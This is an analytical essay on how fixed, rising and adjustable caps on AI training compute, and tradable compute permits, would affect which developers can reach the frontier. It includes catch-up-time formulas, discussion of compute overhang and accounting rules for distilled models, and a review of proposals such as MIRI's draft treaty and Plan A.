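Scharre thought private companies could spend at most tens of billions of dollars a year on training, a limit they would reach in the late 2020s under steady growth. He expected an oligopoly at the frontier. In the extreme case, only the United States, China and the European Union would be able to pay for frontier training.

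The last row shows why a rising cap's starting level matters as well as its growth rate. Nardo's limit gets more expensive to reach every year, which is the condition for narrowing access, but it starts so low that the $10 million developer could afford a training run at the limit until about 2035.

Scharre also expected capabilities to spread quickly beyond the leaders. If 2024 trends continued, the cost of matching a given model would fall roughly a thousandfold in five years, so a model that cost $10 billion in 2028 would cost $160 million to match in 2031 and $10 million in 2033. He cited open equivalents of leading models that were released 35 months after AlphaFold, 14 months after GPT-3 and seven months after GPT-3.5.

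The projections have been fairly accurate on spending and less accurate on dates. Steady growth implied a run of 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, but by the middle of that year no known model had passed even 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute rose 2.2-fold, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, which is close to the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Scharre assumed for the largest run. The group of frontier developers is still small, but at least one company, xAI, has joined it since GPT-4 came out.

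### Being early and being rich

The incumbents in such an oligopoly are usually both early and rich. The difference between being early and being rich matters to a newcomer, because an investor can supply money but not three years of experience. Early movers have several possible advantages, and a rising cap affects each differently.

One is hardware that a rival would need time to build. Epoch AI estimates these lead times for a company's total stock of compute:

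| Investment in compute | What the company has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre and power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

This comes to about one extra year of waiting for every tenfold increase in compute. A developer needs roughly 32,000 H100s, running at 40% of their peak speed, to do a 10²⁶ FLOP run in three months. The chips would cost about $1 billion at 2025 prices, and the developer could buy them in about six months. If the cap grows 1.58-fold a year, the hardware for a cap-level run costs about $1.8 billion after five years, which adds only about three months to the wait. If the cap triples every year, the hardware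 costs about $10 billion after three years, and a newcomer has to build a very large data centre first. Sites and power contracts secured early are therefore worth much more under a fast-rising cap.

A published schedule also takes away some of this advantage. A newcomer knows the largest lawful run for each of the next ten years and can order chips and power accordingly, whereas without a cap it would have to guess how large its rivals' next runs will be. An incumbent can plan the same way, but it can also pay for the order out of revenue.

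Revenue is probably the more lasting advantage. Epoch AI expects investors to fund growth in roughly tenfold steps, checking what each generation of products earns before they pay for the next. A company with paying customers can show them those earnings, but a newcomer has to raise the same money without any, and has to do it again each time the cap rises. Under a fixed cap, the newcomer needs to raise enough for a cap-level run only once, and the price of that run keeps falling.

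A rising cap also favours teams with experience of large runs. Scharre notes that start-ups may lack the people who can keep tens of thousands of chips working efficiently on one model. Under a fixed cap, more teams learn to do a cap-level run each year, and the skill becomes common. Each time the cap rises, the largest lawful run becomes one that nobody has done under the cap before, and the teams that did the previous year's largest run are best prepared for it.

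xAI provides a test of how much these advantages count, since it was rich but late. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, after OpenAI had already trained GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, the company first tried to arrange its training through Oracle's cloud service, then bought the chips itself. It built Colossus, a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes one to two years. The second phase required nearly $10 billion of hardware. Its Grok 3 was then the first model to reach one of the score levels in Scher's study.

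So a latecomer with enough money could do without an existing site, an established business and years of practice. But xAI used compute less efficiently, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet apparently matched Grok 3 with far less. xAI seems to have made up for weaker methods with a larger training run, which a binding cap would have forbidden. Experience therefore matters more, relative to money, when the cap binds the leaders. A single company whose founder could raise billions is weak evidence about what an ordinary newcomer could do, but it does suggest that the oligopoly Scharre projected would depend more on wealth than on seniority.

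### Whether extra compute keeps its value

All this assumes that a larger run is worth having. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even an enormous lead in compute will eventually bring little advantage. They compare a frontier developer, whose spending grows every year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 on a model. Both get the same improvements in chips and methods. Performance follows a scaling law for loss, the model's prediction error:

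loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute, and 1.7 is the part of the error that no model can remove. Because the exponent is small, a tenfold increase in compute removes only 30% of the remaining error. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, algorithms 2.8-fold, and the frontier developer's spending grows 3.57-fold. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the frontier developer's 14-fold. Starting from C₀ = 10²⁰ FLOP, the gap between them is:

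gap in loss = 1070 × [ (3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155) ]

It begins at zero, peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. Under an older scaling law, with an exponent of 0.057, the peak comes at about ten years. The later years are not a literal forecast, since by year twenty the frontier developer would be spending over $100 trillion on a single run. But Gundlach and colleagues find that the result hardly changes if the growth in spending slows or stops after five years.

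If the cap in the running example grows 1.58-fold a year, the $1 billion developer's lead in effective compute over the $10 million developer grows from tenfold to a hundredfold over 19 years. Under the same scaling law, the gap in loss between their models nevertheless falls from about 0.04 to 0.001. If loss is what matters, the early mover's performance advantage therefore shrinks even as its compute lead grows.

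There are good reasons to doubt that loss is what matters. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. Their formula gives about 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and about 220 after twenty years. A difference that an ideal observer can detect in a few paragraphs is small, but it may still decide a close contest. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that their model may fail for systems that learn from their own synthetic data or by trial and error, because these systems are no longer just approximating a fixed body of human text.

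The evidence so far is mixed. Commercial models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have rapidly approached the best models on MMLU-Pro. But these are prices for using a model, which fall faster than the price of training one. When Gundlach and colleagues used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap with the best models looked constant or even growing, and they call the data inconclusive.

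The same research group has since qualified the conclusion. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. On most measures without a limit, the gap persists. It closes on those only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow.

Two measures of the same ability can fall on opposite sides of this line. Suppose a task has n steps, and a model fails each step with a small probability ε. The longest task it can finish with probability q is then:

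n ≈ −ln(q) / ε

Two models' error rates converge because ε can't fall below zero, but the task length n has no limit, and the better model's lead in length never closes. If errors fall at the same rate as loss, ten times the compute allows tasks 1.4 times as long, and a hundred times allows tasks twice as long. In the running example, the $1 billion developer's advantage in task length would slowly grow from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2 as the cap rose.

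The early mover's advantage eventually disappears in markets where customers only need a task done well enough, as with a chess program that can beat any human. But a tiny lead is enough to win when the best model takes the whole prize, such as a contract that goes to the top bidder. Fogelson and colleagues expect both kinds of market to exist. They add that the gap first widens even on measures where it later closes, and that convergence may take a long time, especially if leaders keep their methods secret. A rising cap could therefore favour early movers for a decade or more, a long time for a company or a government, even if compute matters little in the end.

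Some dangerous capabilities are like the chess program. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement may add little harm. A rising cap may then limit the best commercial models to a few developers without preventing others from reaching such a capability.

### Compute overhang

Supporters of a rising cap have an argument for it that has nothing to do with access. Chips keep improving whatever the cap does, so a compute overhang can build up, and if the cap ends or someone breaks it, the next model could be far larger than any before it. For the $1 billion developer in the running example, the largest run it could pay for, as a multiple of the largest lawful run, would be:

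| Cap | Day one | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls threefold a year | 10 | 740 | 13,000 |
| Fixed | 10 | 27 | 54 |
| Rises 1.4-fold a year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rises 1.58-fold a year | 10 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Rises 3-fold a year | 10 | 1 | none |

The overhang stops growing when the cap rises at exactly the break-even rate. If the cap rises more slowly and budgets stay constant, each dollar buys more compute relative to the cap over time. This brings newcomers closer to the cap, but it also increases how far the richest developer could exceed it. A regulator that wants wider access therefore has to accept a growing overhang.

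If a fixed cap ended in year five, the $1 billion developer could do a run 54 times as large as before, and the $100 million developer one 5.4 times as large. The $10 million developer would gain nothing, because its runs were already below the cap. The richest developer's lead over it would jump from less than twofold to a hundredfold in a single training run. If the cap had instead risen 1.58-fold a year, the lead would jump from 18-fold to a hundredfold. In both cases, the developers with the most chips when the cap ends gain the most, whether or not they were in the field when it began. The lead would grow more slowly if those developers had not linked their chips for one large run, or had bought fewer because of the cap.

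Readers of Nardo's post debated this. One wanted the limit to rise slightly faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nardo's limit meets that condition because it doubles every 18 months. This reader argued that a slower limit would create a large and constant overhang, making it relatively easy for someone to rush ahead and build something much better than the best existing models. Another replied that stopping people from exploiting an overhang might be easier than making advanced AI safe on a very short timescale, so a plan shouldn't be rejected merely because it creates one. A third preferred a complete halt until researchers understood the systems better, and pointed out that climate targets do not allow a fixed temperature rise every decade.

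In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, July 2026), Tom Davidson makes a related argument against letting hardware grow. He criticises Plan A, a proposal that *Introducing Plan A* (2026) attributes to Daniel Kokotajlo and his team at the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause AI software progress around 2030 but keep adding compute. Davidson compares the accumulating chips to dry tinder stacked inside a city while a fire waits at the gates.

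His numbers start from the plan's supplement, which implies that total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software, about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 5² = 25 times as fast as in 2030, and if it collapsed in 2040, 5⁴ or about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

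More companies and countries would also have enough hardware to start one, and each would have a reason to move first if it suspected the others might. Davidson worries in particular that China, which now has far less compute than the United States, would enter such a race with a much smaller disadvantage.

The speed-up is probably exaggerated, because some parts of research, such as an experiment that must run for a week, take time however many chips are available. If a tenth of the year consists of such waiting and everything else goes 600 times as fast, the explosion would take about 37 days instead of less than one. That would still be alarmingly fast for a government that had planned for a year, so the objection weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. Davidson concedes that the overhang adds little risk if disaster is nearly certain anyway. It adds most if, without the deal, a shortage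 of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether.

Davidson's argument also shows a limit to the case for a rising cap. Raising the cap lets developers use their chips in larger lawful runs, so the next model is less of a jump when the cap ends, but it doesn't reduce the total number of chips, which would drive automated research. A government worried about automated research has to limit hardware itself. Davidson leans towards limiting hardware at first, with slow progress in software, because governments can add chips later but would find it very hard to get anyone to destroy them. He admits that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that larger models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that don't.

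If a ban on new chips stopped the price of compute from falling, the break-even rate with constant budgets would drop from 1.4 to 1. Even a slow rise in the cap would then reduce the number of developers able to reach it.

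## Models trained before the cap, and how long newcomers need to match them

A newcomer that can afford a training run at the cap may still be far behind the best model in use, because an incumbent may have trained that model before the cap began. How long the newcomer needs to catch up depends at least as much on the cap's initial level as on whether the cap then stays fixed or rises.

### The catch-up time

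Permitted effective compute starts at K₀, the cap on day one, and grows each year by a factor m, which is the growth of the cap multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A new model can match the strongest pre-cap model, with its effective compute of E*, when:

K₀ × m^t = E*

Taking logarithms and solving for t gives the catch-up time:

t = ln(E* / K₀) / ln m

Suppose the old model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as the largest known runs of late 2025, and the cap starts at 10²⁴, the level in MIRI's draft treaty. The gap is 500-fold. If efficiency triples every year:

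fixed cap: m = 3, so t = 6.215 / 1.099 = 5.7 years

cap rising 58% a year: m = 1.58 × 3 = 4.74, so t = 6.215 / 1.556 = 4.0 years

cap lowered threefold a year: m = 1, so the gap never closes

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the fixed cap gives 2.7 years and the rising cap 2.3. A cap lowered tenfold a year to match still never closes the gap. The same formula gives these waits, in years, for other starting levels:

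| Starting cap (FLOP) | Fixed, threefold gains | Rising 58%, threefold gains | Fixed, tenfold gains | Rising 58%, tenfold gains | Lowered to cancel gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | never |
| 10²⁵ | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | never |
| 10²⁶ | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | never |
| 10²⁷ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If efficiency gains are threefold and the cap starts at 10²⁴, letting the cap rise saves newcomers 1.7 years, while starting it ten times higher saves them 2.1. The last row shows the cap that Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human*. That cap exceeds the old model's training compute, so the law never stops anyone from matching that model, even if the cap falls with every gain in efficiency.

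These are the waits the caps impose, but a developer also needs enough money for the training run. At the running example's prices, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs $1 million on day one and about $150,000 after 5.7 years, so all three developers can afford it by then and catch up at the same time. With a cap of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷, the $10 million developer is limited by its budget instead. It starts 50-fold behind the old model, gains 4.2-fold a year and needs 2.7 years to catch up, the same as with no cap. That developer therefore catches up three years sooner under a declining cap that starts at 10²⁷ than under a fixed cap of 10²⁴.

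The old model's owner also has to wait before it can lawfully train anything better. But until then it can keep selling the old model, and nobody can train a rival to it.

### Old models that improve and methods that stay secret

The formula assumes that the old model does not improve after the cap begins. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow 10²³ FLOP of further training, only a five-thousandth of what the old model in the example took. But Heim and Koessler cite estimates that work after pre-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. An owner that had done little of this work before the cap began could therefore widen the gap to between 2,500-fold and 10,000-fold. Under a fixed cap with threefold gains, newcomers would then need 7.1 to 8.4 years to catch up.

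The draft sets this limit for each post-training run, and its definitions leave open whether several runs on one model add up. Its definition of frontier training methods also excludes prompting and anything else that leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so an owner could keep improving its product that way. If the old model's effective compute grows by a factor u each year, newcomers gain on it by only m / u, and the catch-up time becomes:

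t = ln(E* / K₀) / ln(m / u)

With m = 3 and u = 1.5, that is nine years.

An allowance proportional to the old model's training compute would favour incumbents far more. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties under EU guidelines only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. That is a sensible way to spare small firms paperwork, but in a cap the same rule would let the old model's owner add 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP to it, 170 times as much as a newcomer could use in total.

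Newcomers can also improve old models if the owners have published them. Suppose the best published model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A newcomer could offer a refined version from the first day and would be tenfold behind the leader in training compute instead of 500-fold. It would still need 5.7 years to train a model equal to the leader's from scratch.

Private methods lengthen the wait. If the owner trained the old model with methods three times as efficient as the published ones, newcomers face a 1,500-fold gap and need 6.7 years to close it. The owner can match its own model after 5.7 years, so for a year only the owner can train models at that level. If secrecy also limits newcomers to a twofold yearly gain, closing the original 500-fold gap alone takes nine years. The wait is also nine years if methods stay public but yield only a twofold yearly gain for runs of 10²⁴ FLOP because they help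 small runs less than large ones.

The research restrictions drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would have a much larger effect. If they cut the yearly gain in efficiency to 1.2-fold, a fixed cap would keep newcomers behind the old model for 34 years. The drafters would hardly count this as a failure, because they would keep new models below the existing frontier as a precaution. MIRI's aim for a threshold is to prevent superintelligence, which it distinguishes from the stricter aim of preventing any model better than the existing ones. Someone worried about job losses might want the stricter aim, because even small improvements could put people out of work.

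The 500-fold gap may overstate how far behind newcomers would be. Scher and colleagues describe gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as near the frontier of 2025, and it took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the old model's compute. If customers would accept a model of that quality, newcomers have only a fivefold gap to close, which takes 1.5 years with threefold annual gains or about eight months with tenfold gains. But OpenAI had stronger models to learn from when it trained gpt-oss-120B, and a newcomer might not. A model that does nearly as well on benchmarks may also fall well short on long tasks, where small differences in error rates add up. The formula therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the time needed to match the old model at everything, but overestimates the time needed to match it at most of what people pay for.

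### Which date sets the starting level

Negotiators who want to limit the growth of training runs have to agree on a baseline date, whose largest run sets the starting level. Nardo points out in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* that using the day they sign, the obvious choice, rewards anyone who delays the talks.

The reward for delay would be large. Because the largest runs were growing by 0.5 OOMs a year and the limit would grow by only 0.2, each year of delay would raise the limit by 0.3 OOMs, or a factor of two, in every later year. Signing in 2026 instead of 2022 would make it 16 times as high. GPT-4 exceeds the limit under Nardo's own baseline of 1 January 2022.

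An early baseline removes the reward for delaying the talks, but it increases the reward for rushing to finish a large run before the limit takes effect, because it sets a lower limit, which protects the resulting model from competition for longer. Under a fixed cap with threefold yearly gains, a pre-cap run ten times as large keeps its owner ahead for another 2.1 years. If the cap falls fast enough to cancel the gains, the extra lead is permanent.

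If the largest runs kept growing by 0.5 OOMs a year during the two years that MIRI's agreement might need to take effect, the gap in the example would widen from 500-fold to 5,000-fold, and newcomers' wait would grow from 5.7 to 7.8 years. To discourage such growth, governments would have to restrict the use of the old models, for instance by banning any that exceed the limit and were trained after the talks were announced.

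The EU's AI Act gives providers that put a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. Extra time works for duties such as documentation, which a company can complete later. But a company can't undo training it has already done, so a compute cap can only exempt an old model that is over the limit or force its owner to withdraw it.

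### Second-class developers and the nuclear comparison

One commenter on Nardo's post argued that the ceiling should be set at the current frontier rather than at a pre-GPT-4 level. With the lower ceiling, the commenter said, everyone who had not trained their own GPT-4 would have to agree to be "2nd-class entities until 2029", which would make adoption much less likely. The commenter added that it is very difficult to discuss nuclear non-proliferation when some people already have the weapons.

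Under Nardo's limit, newcomers could not match GPT-4's training compute until 2029, but they could probably match its capability sooner. When GPT-4 came out, the limit was about one-sixteenth of the 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train it. At 58% growth a year, the limit takes six years to reach that figure. If efficiency also triples each year, permitted effective compute reaches it in 1.8 years, by the end of 2024. But if regulators apply Nardo's rule on algorithmic innovations to every gain in efficiency, the wait is six years again and the objection holds in full.

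The reply to the nuclear comparison was that non-proliferation worked even though the treaty let several countries keep their weapons. The commenter answered that it worked because those countries had all the power and could threaten the rest with embargo, invasion or annihilation. OpenAI cannot use GPT-4 to enforce a monopoly in this way. Of the five countries outside the treaty, three or four built nuclear weapons anyway.

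That answer is stronger against a company that tries to protect its own lead than against a treaty. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would be the enforcers, with the same means of pressure that the nuclear powers had and the same difficulty in persuading others that the arrangement is fair. Miotti and Scher and colleagues both draw on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in drafting a global cap. Scher and colleagues' preamble follows the treaty's bargain, in which countries that give up the dangerous technology share in the benefits of the safe uses. A country without a pre-cap model would be second-class in what it may own, but it could still use other countries' models if the bargain held.

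The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states down. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and acquired weapons, and North Korea did so after leaving. That record is good by ordinary standards, but it would be a failure for an agreement on superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues think nobody can be allowed to build even once. A few defectors might be tolerable under a cap meant only to slow the field down.

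Scher and colleagues also cite treaties that set limits below what the parties already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and START in 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. These treaties show that such limits are politically possible, which answers part of the commenter's objection. But they made the strongest parties give up weapons they owned, whereas the AI draft limits new training and lets incumbents keep their existing models. Incumbents therefore give up less under the draft, and newcomers have more reason to complain.

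### Runs that build on an older model

A new training run that starts from an older model's parameters or uses its outputs as training data may be lawful only if the older model's compute does not count towards the cap.

Nardo's footprint rule counts a base model's compute in full and adds the footprints of any models a developer combines into one, so a large model can't pass as several small ones. The listed rules don't cover a model that starts from random parameters and learns from another model's outputs, so only the new model's own training counts. Nardo calls the list non-exhaustive, and a later version could cover such models.

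A causal-history rule goes further and counts every computation that could have affected the result. Aguirre's version includes base models and the larger models behind distilled ones, then applies the same rule to the models behind those. Heim and Koessler note that a recital of the EU's AI Act also counts the generation of synthetic data, and Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* that a distilled model's total includes the compute of the original.

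Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count everything a developer spends upstream, including on models it distils. They point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, from which the company partly distilled it. But they would exempt resources that were already freely available, because these give everyone the same capabilities without effort. A regulator could still count anything the developer itself released in the previous six months or so, to stop it from publishing a half-finished model and then building on it without the earlier training being counted.

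Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, with the old model of 5 × 10²⁶, the rules give these results:

| Run | Only new FLOP count | Footprint rule | Causal-history rule | Causal history, free resources exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine the old model with 10²² FLOP | Lawful | Banned | Banned | Lawful if the old model is public |
| Train a new model on the old one's outputs, with 5 × 10²³ FLOP | Lawful | Lawful | Banned | Lawful if the old model is public |
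| Train a new model on human-written text, with 10²⁴ FLOP | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

The footprint rule is the best of the first three for newcomers, provided they can get the old model's outputs. It stops the owner from training the old model further but lets newcomers learn from it. Suppose that learning from it raises their yearly gain from threefold to tenfold. They then catch up in 2.7 years under a fixed cap. If only new FLOP count, newcomers learn just as fast, but the owner can refine the old model by the equivalent of a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. Newcomers then need 3.4 to 4.0 years. Under the causal-history rule, nobody may build on the old model, so newcomers stay at the threefold gain and need 5.7 years.

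This ranking depends on whether newcomers can access the old model. Under the footprint rule, an owner that refuses to serve rivals would be the only one able to distil its model. It could match the old model with a new one in 2.7 years, while newcomers would still need 5.7. The causal-history rule restricts owners and newcomers equally, which protects newcomers from an incumbent that withholds outputs but makes everyone wait longer.

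According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", is more efficient than ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute or data, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. Models trained before the cap already exist. If their training compute doesn't count toward the cap, any developer with access to them can use them as teachers without using up its allowance on training one. If it does count, a developer would have to fit both teacher and student under the cap, and would often do better to train one model directly.

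Exempting free resources is even better for newcomers when strong models are public, because newcomers can refine those models and learn from them. The owner of a closed model would have to count its training compute in full. The exemption is also the riskiest rule for a government that fears new capabilities, because anyone could add up to 10²⁴ FLOP of new training to the strongest published model. Casper and colleagues wrote about thresholds that trigger duties, and they leave open how to treat a public model already above the threshold.

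A causal-history rule needs a stopping point, because so much of the web now contains machine-written text. Aguirre would stop counting wherever a person has significantly changed the material. A regulator could instead exempt data that provably existed before a certain date, such as September 2021, over a year before ChatGPT was released. Everyone can use old archives, but a rich company can also pay people to write new material, which adds nothing to its FLOP count. A newcomer is more likely to rely on recent web pages, whose origin it often can't establish. Aguirre's rule counts a teacher's whole training compute however little of its output a developer uses, so under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, even a little unedited text from the old model would make the run unlawful.

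## Adjustable caps, tradable permits and shared algorithms

A regulator can raise and lower a cap as events require instead of following a single schedule. It can also leave single training runs alone and limit something else, such as the supply of chips, the secrecy of research or the share of its computing that a company spends on new models. Each of these designs changes who can reach the frontier.

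### A cap that moves both ways

A two-way cap rises slightly every day on a published schedule. A neutral international board of experts can vote to cut it after a discovery that makes training more efficient. The small daily increases avoid the sudden jump in capability that could follow the end of a pause. At 20% a year, for example, the cap would rise by 0.05% a day.

The cuts affect newcomers more than the daily rise does, and the effect depends on who knows the new method. Suppose that on day one of the running example someone discovers a way to train ten times as efficiently. The last three columns give the effective compute of each developer's best lawful model, where 1 is day-one capability.

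| Who knows the method, and what the board does | Cap (FLOP) | $1 billion developer | $100 million developer | $10 million developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discovery | 10²⁶ | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Everyone; no cut | 10²⁶ | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Everyone; tenfold cut | 10²⁵ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the $1 billion developer; no cut | 10²⁶ | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Only the $1 billion developer; tenfold cut | 10²⁵ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
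| Only the $10 million developer; no cut | 10²⁶ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the $10 million developer; tenfold cut | 10²⁵ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

If the discoverer publishes the algorithm, all three developers can reach the frontier once the cap is cut. A run at the new cap costs $10 million, which the smallest developer can afford immediately instead of after 6.8 years.

If the richest developer keeps the method secret and the board learns of it only through inspectors, the cut prevents a stronger model but also lowers the $100 million developer's best lawful model to a tenth of day-one capability. The richest developer is still ten times ahead of the $100 million developer, as it would have been without the cut.

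If the smallest developer makes a discovery and keeps it secret from its competitors, the method alone lets it match its richest rival. A cut in the cap would then put it ten times ahead of both competitors and would not limit its training, because it could only afford 10²⁵ FLOP anyway. A small company therefore has a reason to report its discovery to the board in confidence, while a rich company that did so would lose capability without gaining on its rivals. The board could remove the small company's advantage by publishing every method that leads to a cut, but then few companies would volunteer one.

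The board also has to act quickly. A cap-level run may take only about three months, so if the board takes longer than that to act, the discoverer may already have a model with ten times day-one capability. If the board then offsets every later efficiency gain and only the 20% yearly rise remains, nobody else can lawfully match that model for 12.6 years.

### Permits for total compute

A per-run cap limits the size of each training run but not the number of runs. A limit on total compute lets developers concentrate that total in one run. If ten developers hold permits for 10²⁶ FLOP each and one buys all the others' permits, it can do a single run of 10²⁷ FLOP. A government worried about the largest model therefore still needs a per-run cap.

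Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, adapt the permit markets that governments use for air pollution. They would limit only inference, the computing that companies use to run finished models for customers, because they think a cap on development would be too harsh on research. They estimate that OpenAI's inference takes around 10²⁷ FLOP a year, about as much as the largest training runs.

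A governing body would give company i a free yearly allowance of:

A_i = O_i × B × C_i

O_i is the company's output in FLOP, B is a benchmark for energy per FLOP, and C_i is an adjustment that the regulator could lower for a company that behaves like a monopolist. A company that uses 20% less energy per FLOP than the benchmark has a fifth of its allowance left to sell. Bornstein and Bedi hope that small, efficient companies will get part of their income from such sales.

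Their formal model balances performance against cost. A company that uses x FLOP suffers a loss of x^(−k), which shrinks as x grows, and pays a per FLOP. With no permits it uses:

x* = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

With permits that trade at a price b per FLOP, it uses:

x* = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

The second quantity is always smaller, because every FLOP the company performs uses up a permit it could have sold. With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, for instance, the company cuts its use from 10 units to 5. The scheme leaves it better off if it received permits for more than about 6.7 units, and worse off if it received fewer.

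The company's allowance does not appear in the formula for x*, so in this model the way a government hands out permits affects how rich each company is but not how much computing it does. That is hard to believe of a start-up that cannot borrow. The model also takes the permit price as given, so a tax of b per FLOP would reduce computing just as much. Because each company's allowance grows with its output, the total can rise unless the benchmark falls fast enough. This makes the scheme closer to an efficiency standard than to a cap.

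The scheme affects access to the frontier only by changing how much developers can spend. If the $10 million developer in the running example earned an extra $1 million from permits for each run, it could afford a cap-level run after 6.6 years instead of 6.8. An equally efficient large company would earn more, in proportion to its size.

### Past use, population or auction

Permits that cover training would affect newcomers directly. The simplest way to hand them out is by past use, which Bornstein and Bedi call grandfathering. Each company receives a fraction γ of what it used in a baseline period, H_i:

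A_i = γ × H_i

A newcomer has no past use and receives nothing. How much this hurts depends on how scarce permits are. Take two developers with $100 million each, where 10²⁶ FLOP of computing costs $100 million before permits. The incumbent used 10²⁶ FLOP in the baseline year and gets free permits for 90% of that. Both spend everything they have on computing and permits:

| Price of a permit, relative to the computing it covers | Newcomer, either rule (FLOP) | Incumbent, auction | Incumbent, permits by past use |
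|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 | 9.1 × 10²⁴ | 9.1 × 10²⁴ | 9.1 × 10²⁵ |

The incumbent's advantage is 9% when permits are cheap and tenfold at the highest price. A baseline that moves with recent use is less harsh on newcomers, because a newcomer that buys permits now gets free ones later. It also rewards companies for using more compute.

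An auction treats early and late developers alike but still favours rich ones. The $1 billion developer can buy a hundred times as many permits as the $10 million one. Unless the government limits holdings, it could also buy extra permits to keep them from rivals. Companies may also move to countries that charge nothing, which is why Bornstein and Bedi prefer free permits.

Permits can be allocated by population among countries, but not among companies. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. Allocating permits by past use would therefore give the United States five times as many as China. Allocating them by population would give China about four times as many as the United States, and nearly three-quarters of all permits would go to countries outside the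 United States, China and the EU. Most of those countries have no developer that could use the permits, so they would probably sell them and gain income rather than a place at the frontier.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Kokotajlo and others, July 2026) makes the most ambitious use of permits. It is a year-by-year scenario, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its main plan, Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes spreading power across more companies and countries as one of the plan's main methods.

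The two countries would limit the growth of their total production of chips and robots to fourfold a year, and companies would trade permits under that limit. In the scenario, AI-run industry could grow faster than that, so permits are scarce and expensive by the early 2030s.

A quota changes the running example's assumption that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many FLOP each year. When supply is limited, buyers bid up the price, and cheaper manufacturing mainly benefits whoever holds the permits. If permits doubled the price of compute, the $10 million developer would wait 8.9 years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 6.8. If permit prices rose as fast as chip prices fell, it could never afford one. A quota can therefore keep poorer developers from reaching the frontier even when total compute quadruples every year.

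Plan A has a separate rule for individual models. *Introducing Plan A* describes a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate, while existing companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek keep training models for business. The ceiling holds back the leaders and gives followers time to catch up, regardless of the permit price.

Small users might come under the permit system too. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to roughly double, governments might need to require permits for it, or a redesign that makes the chips useless for AI training. Hobbyists would then lose the cheapest way to train a model.

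A growth limit applied to each country separately allocates shares by past use. If the United States and China both quadruple production, the American lead in computing stays at about five to one. China might accept that in exchange for an equal ceiling on capability, which would hold the United States, currently ahead, to a tie. An equal growth limit would also protect China's lead in industrial and humanoid robots. A per-person rule would reverse the American lead in computing but leave China ahead in robots, though probably by less, so the United States would have more reason to oppose it.

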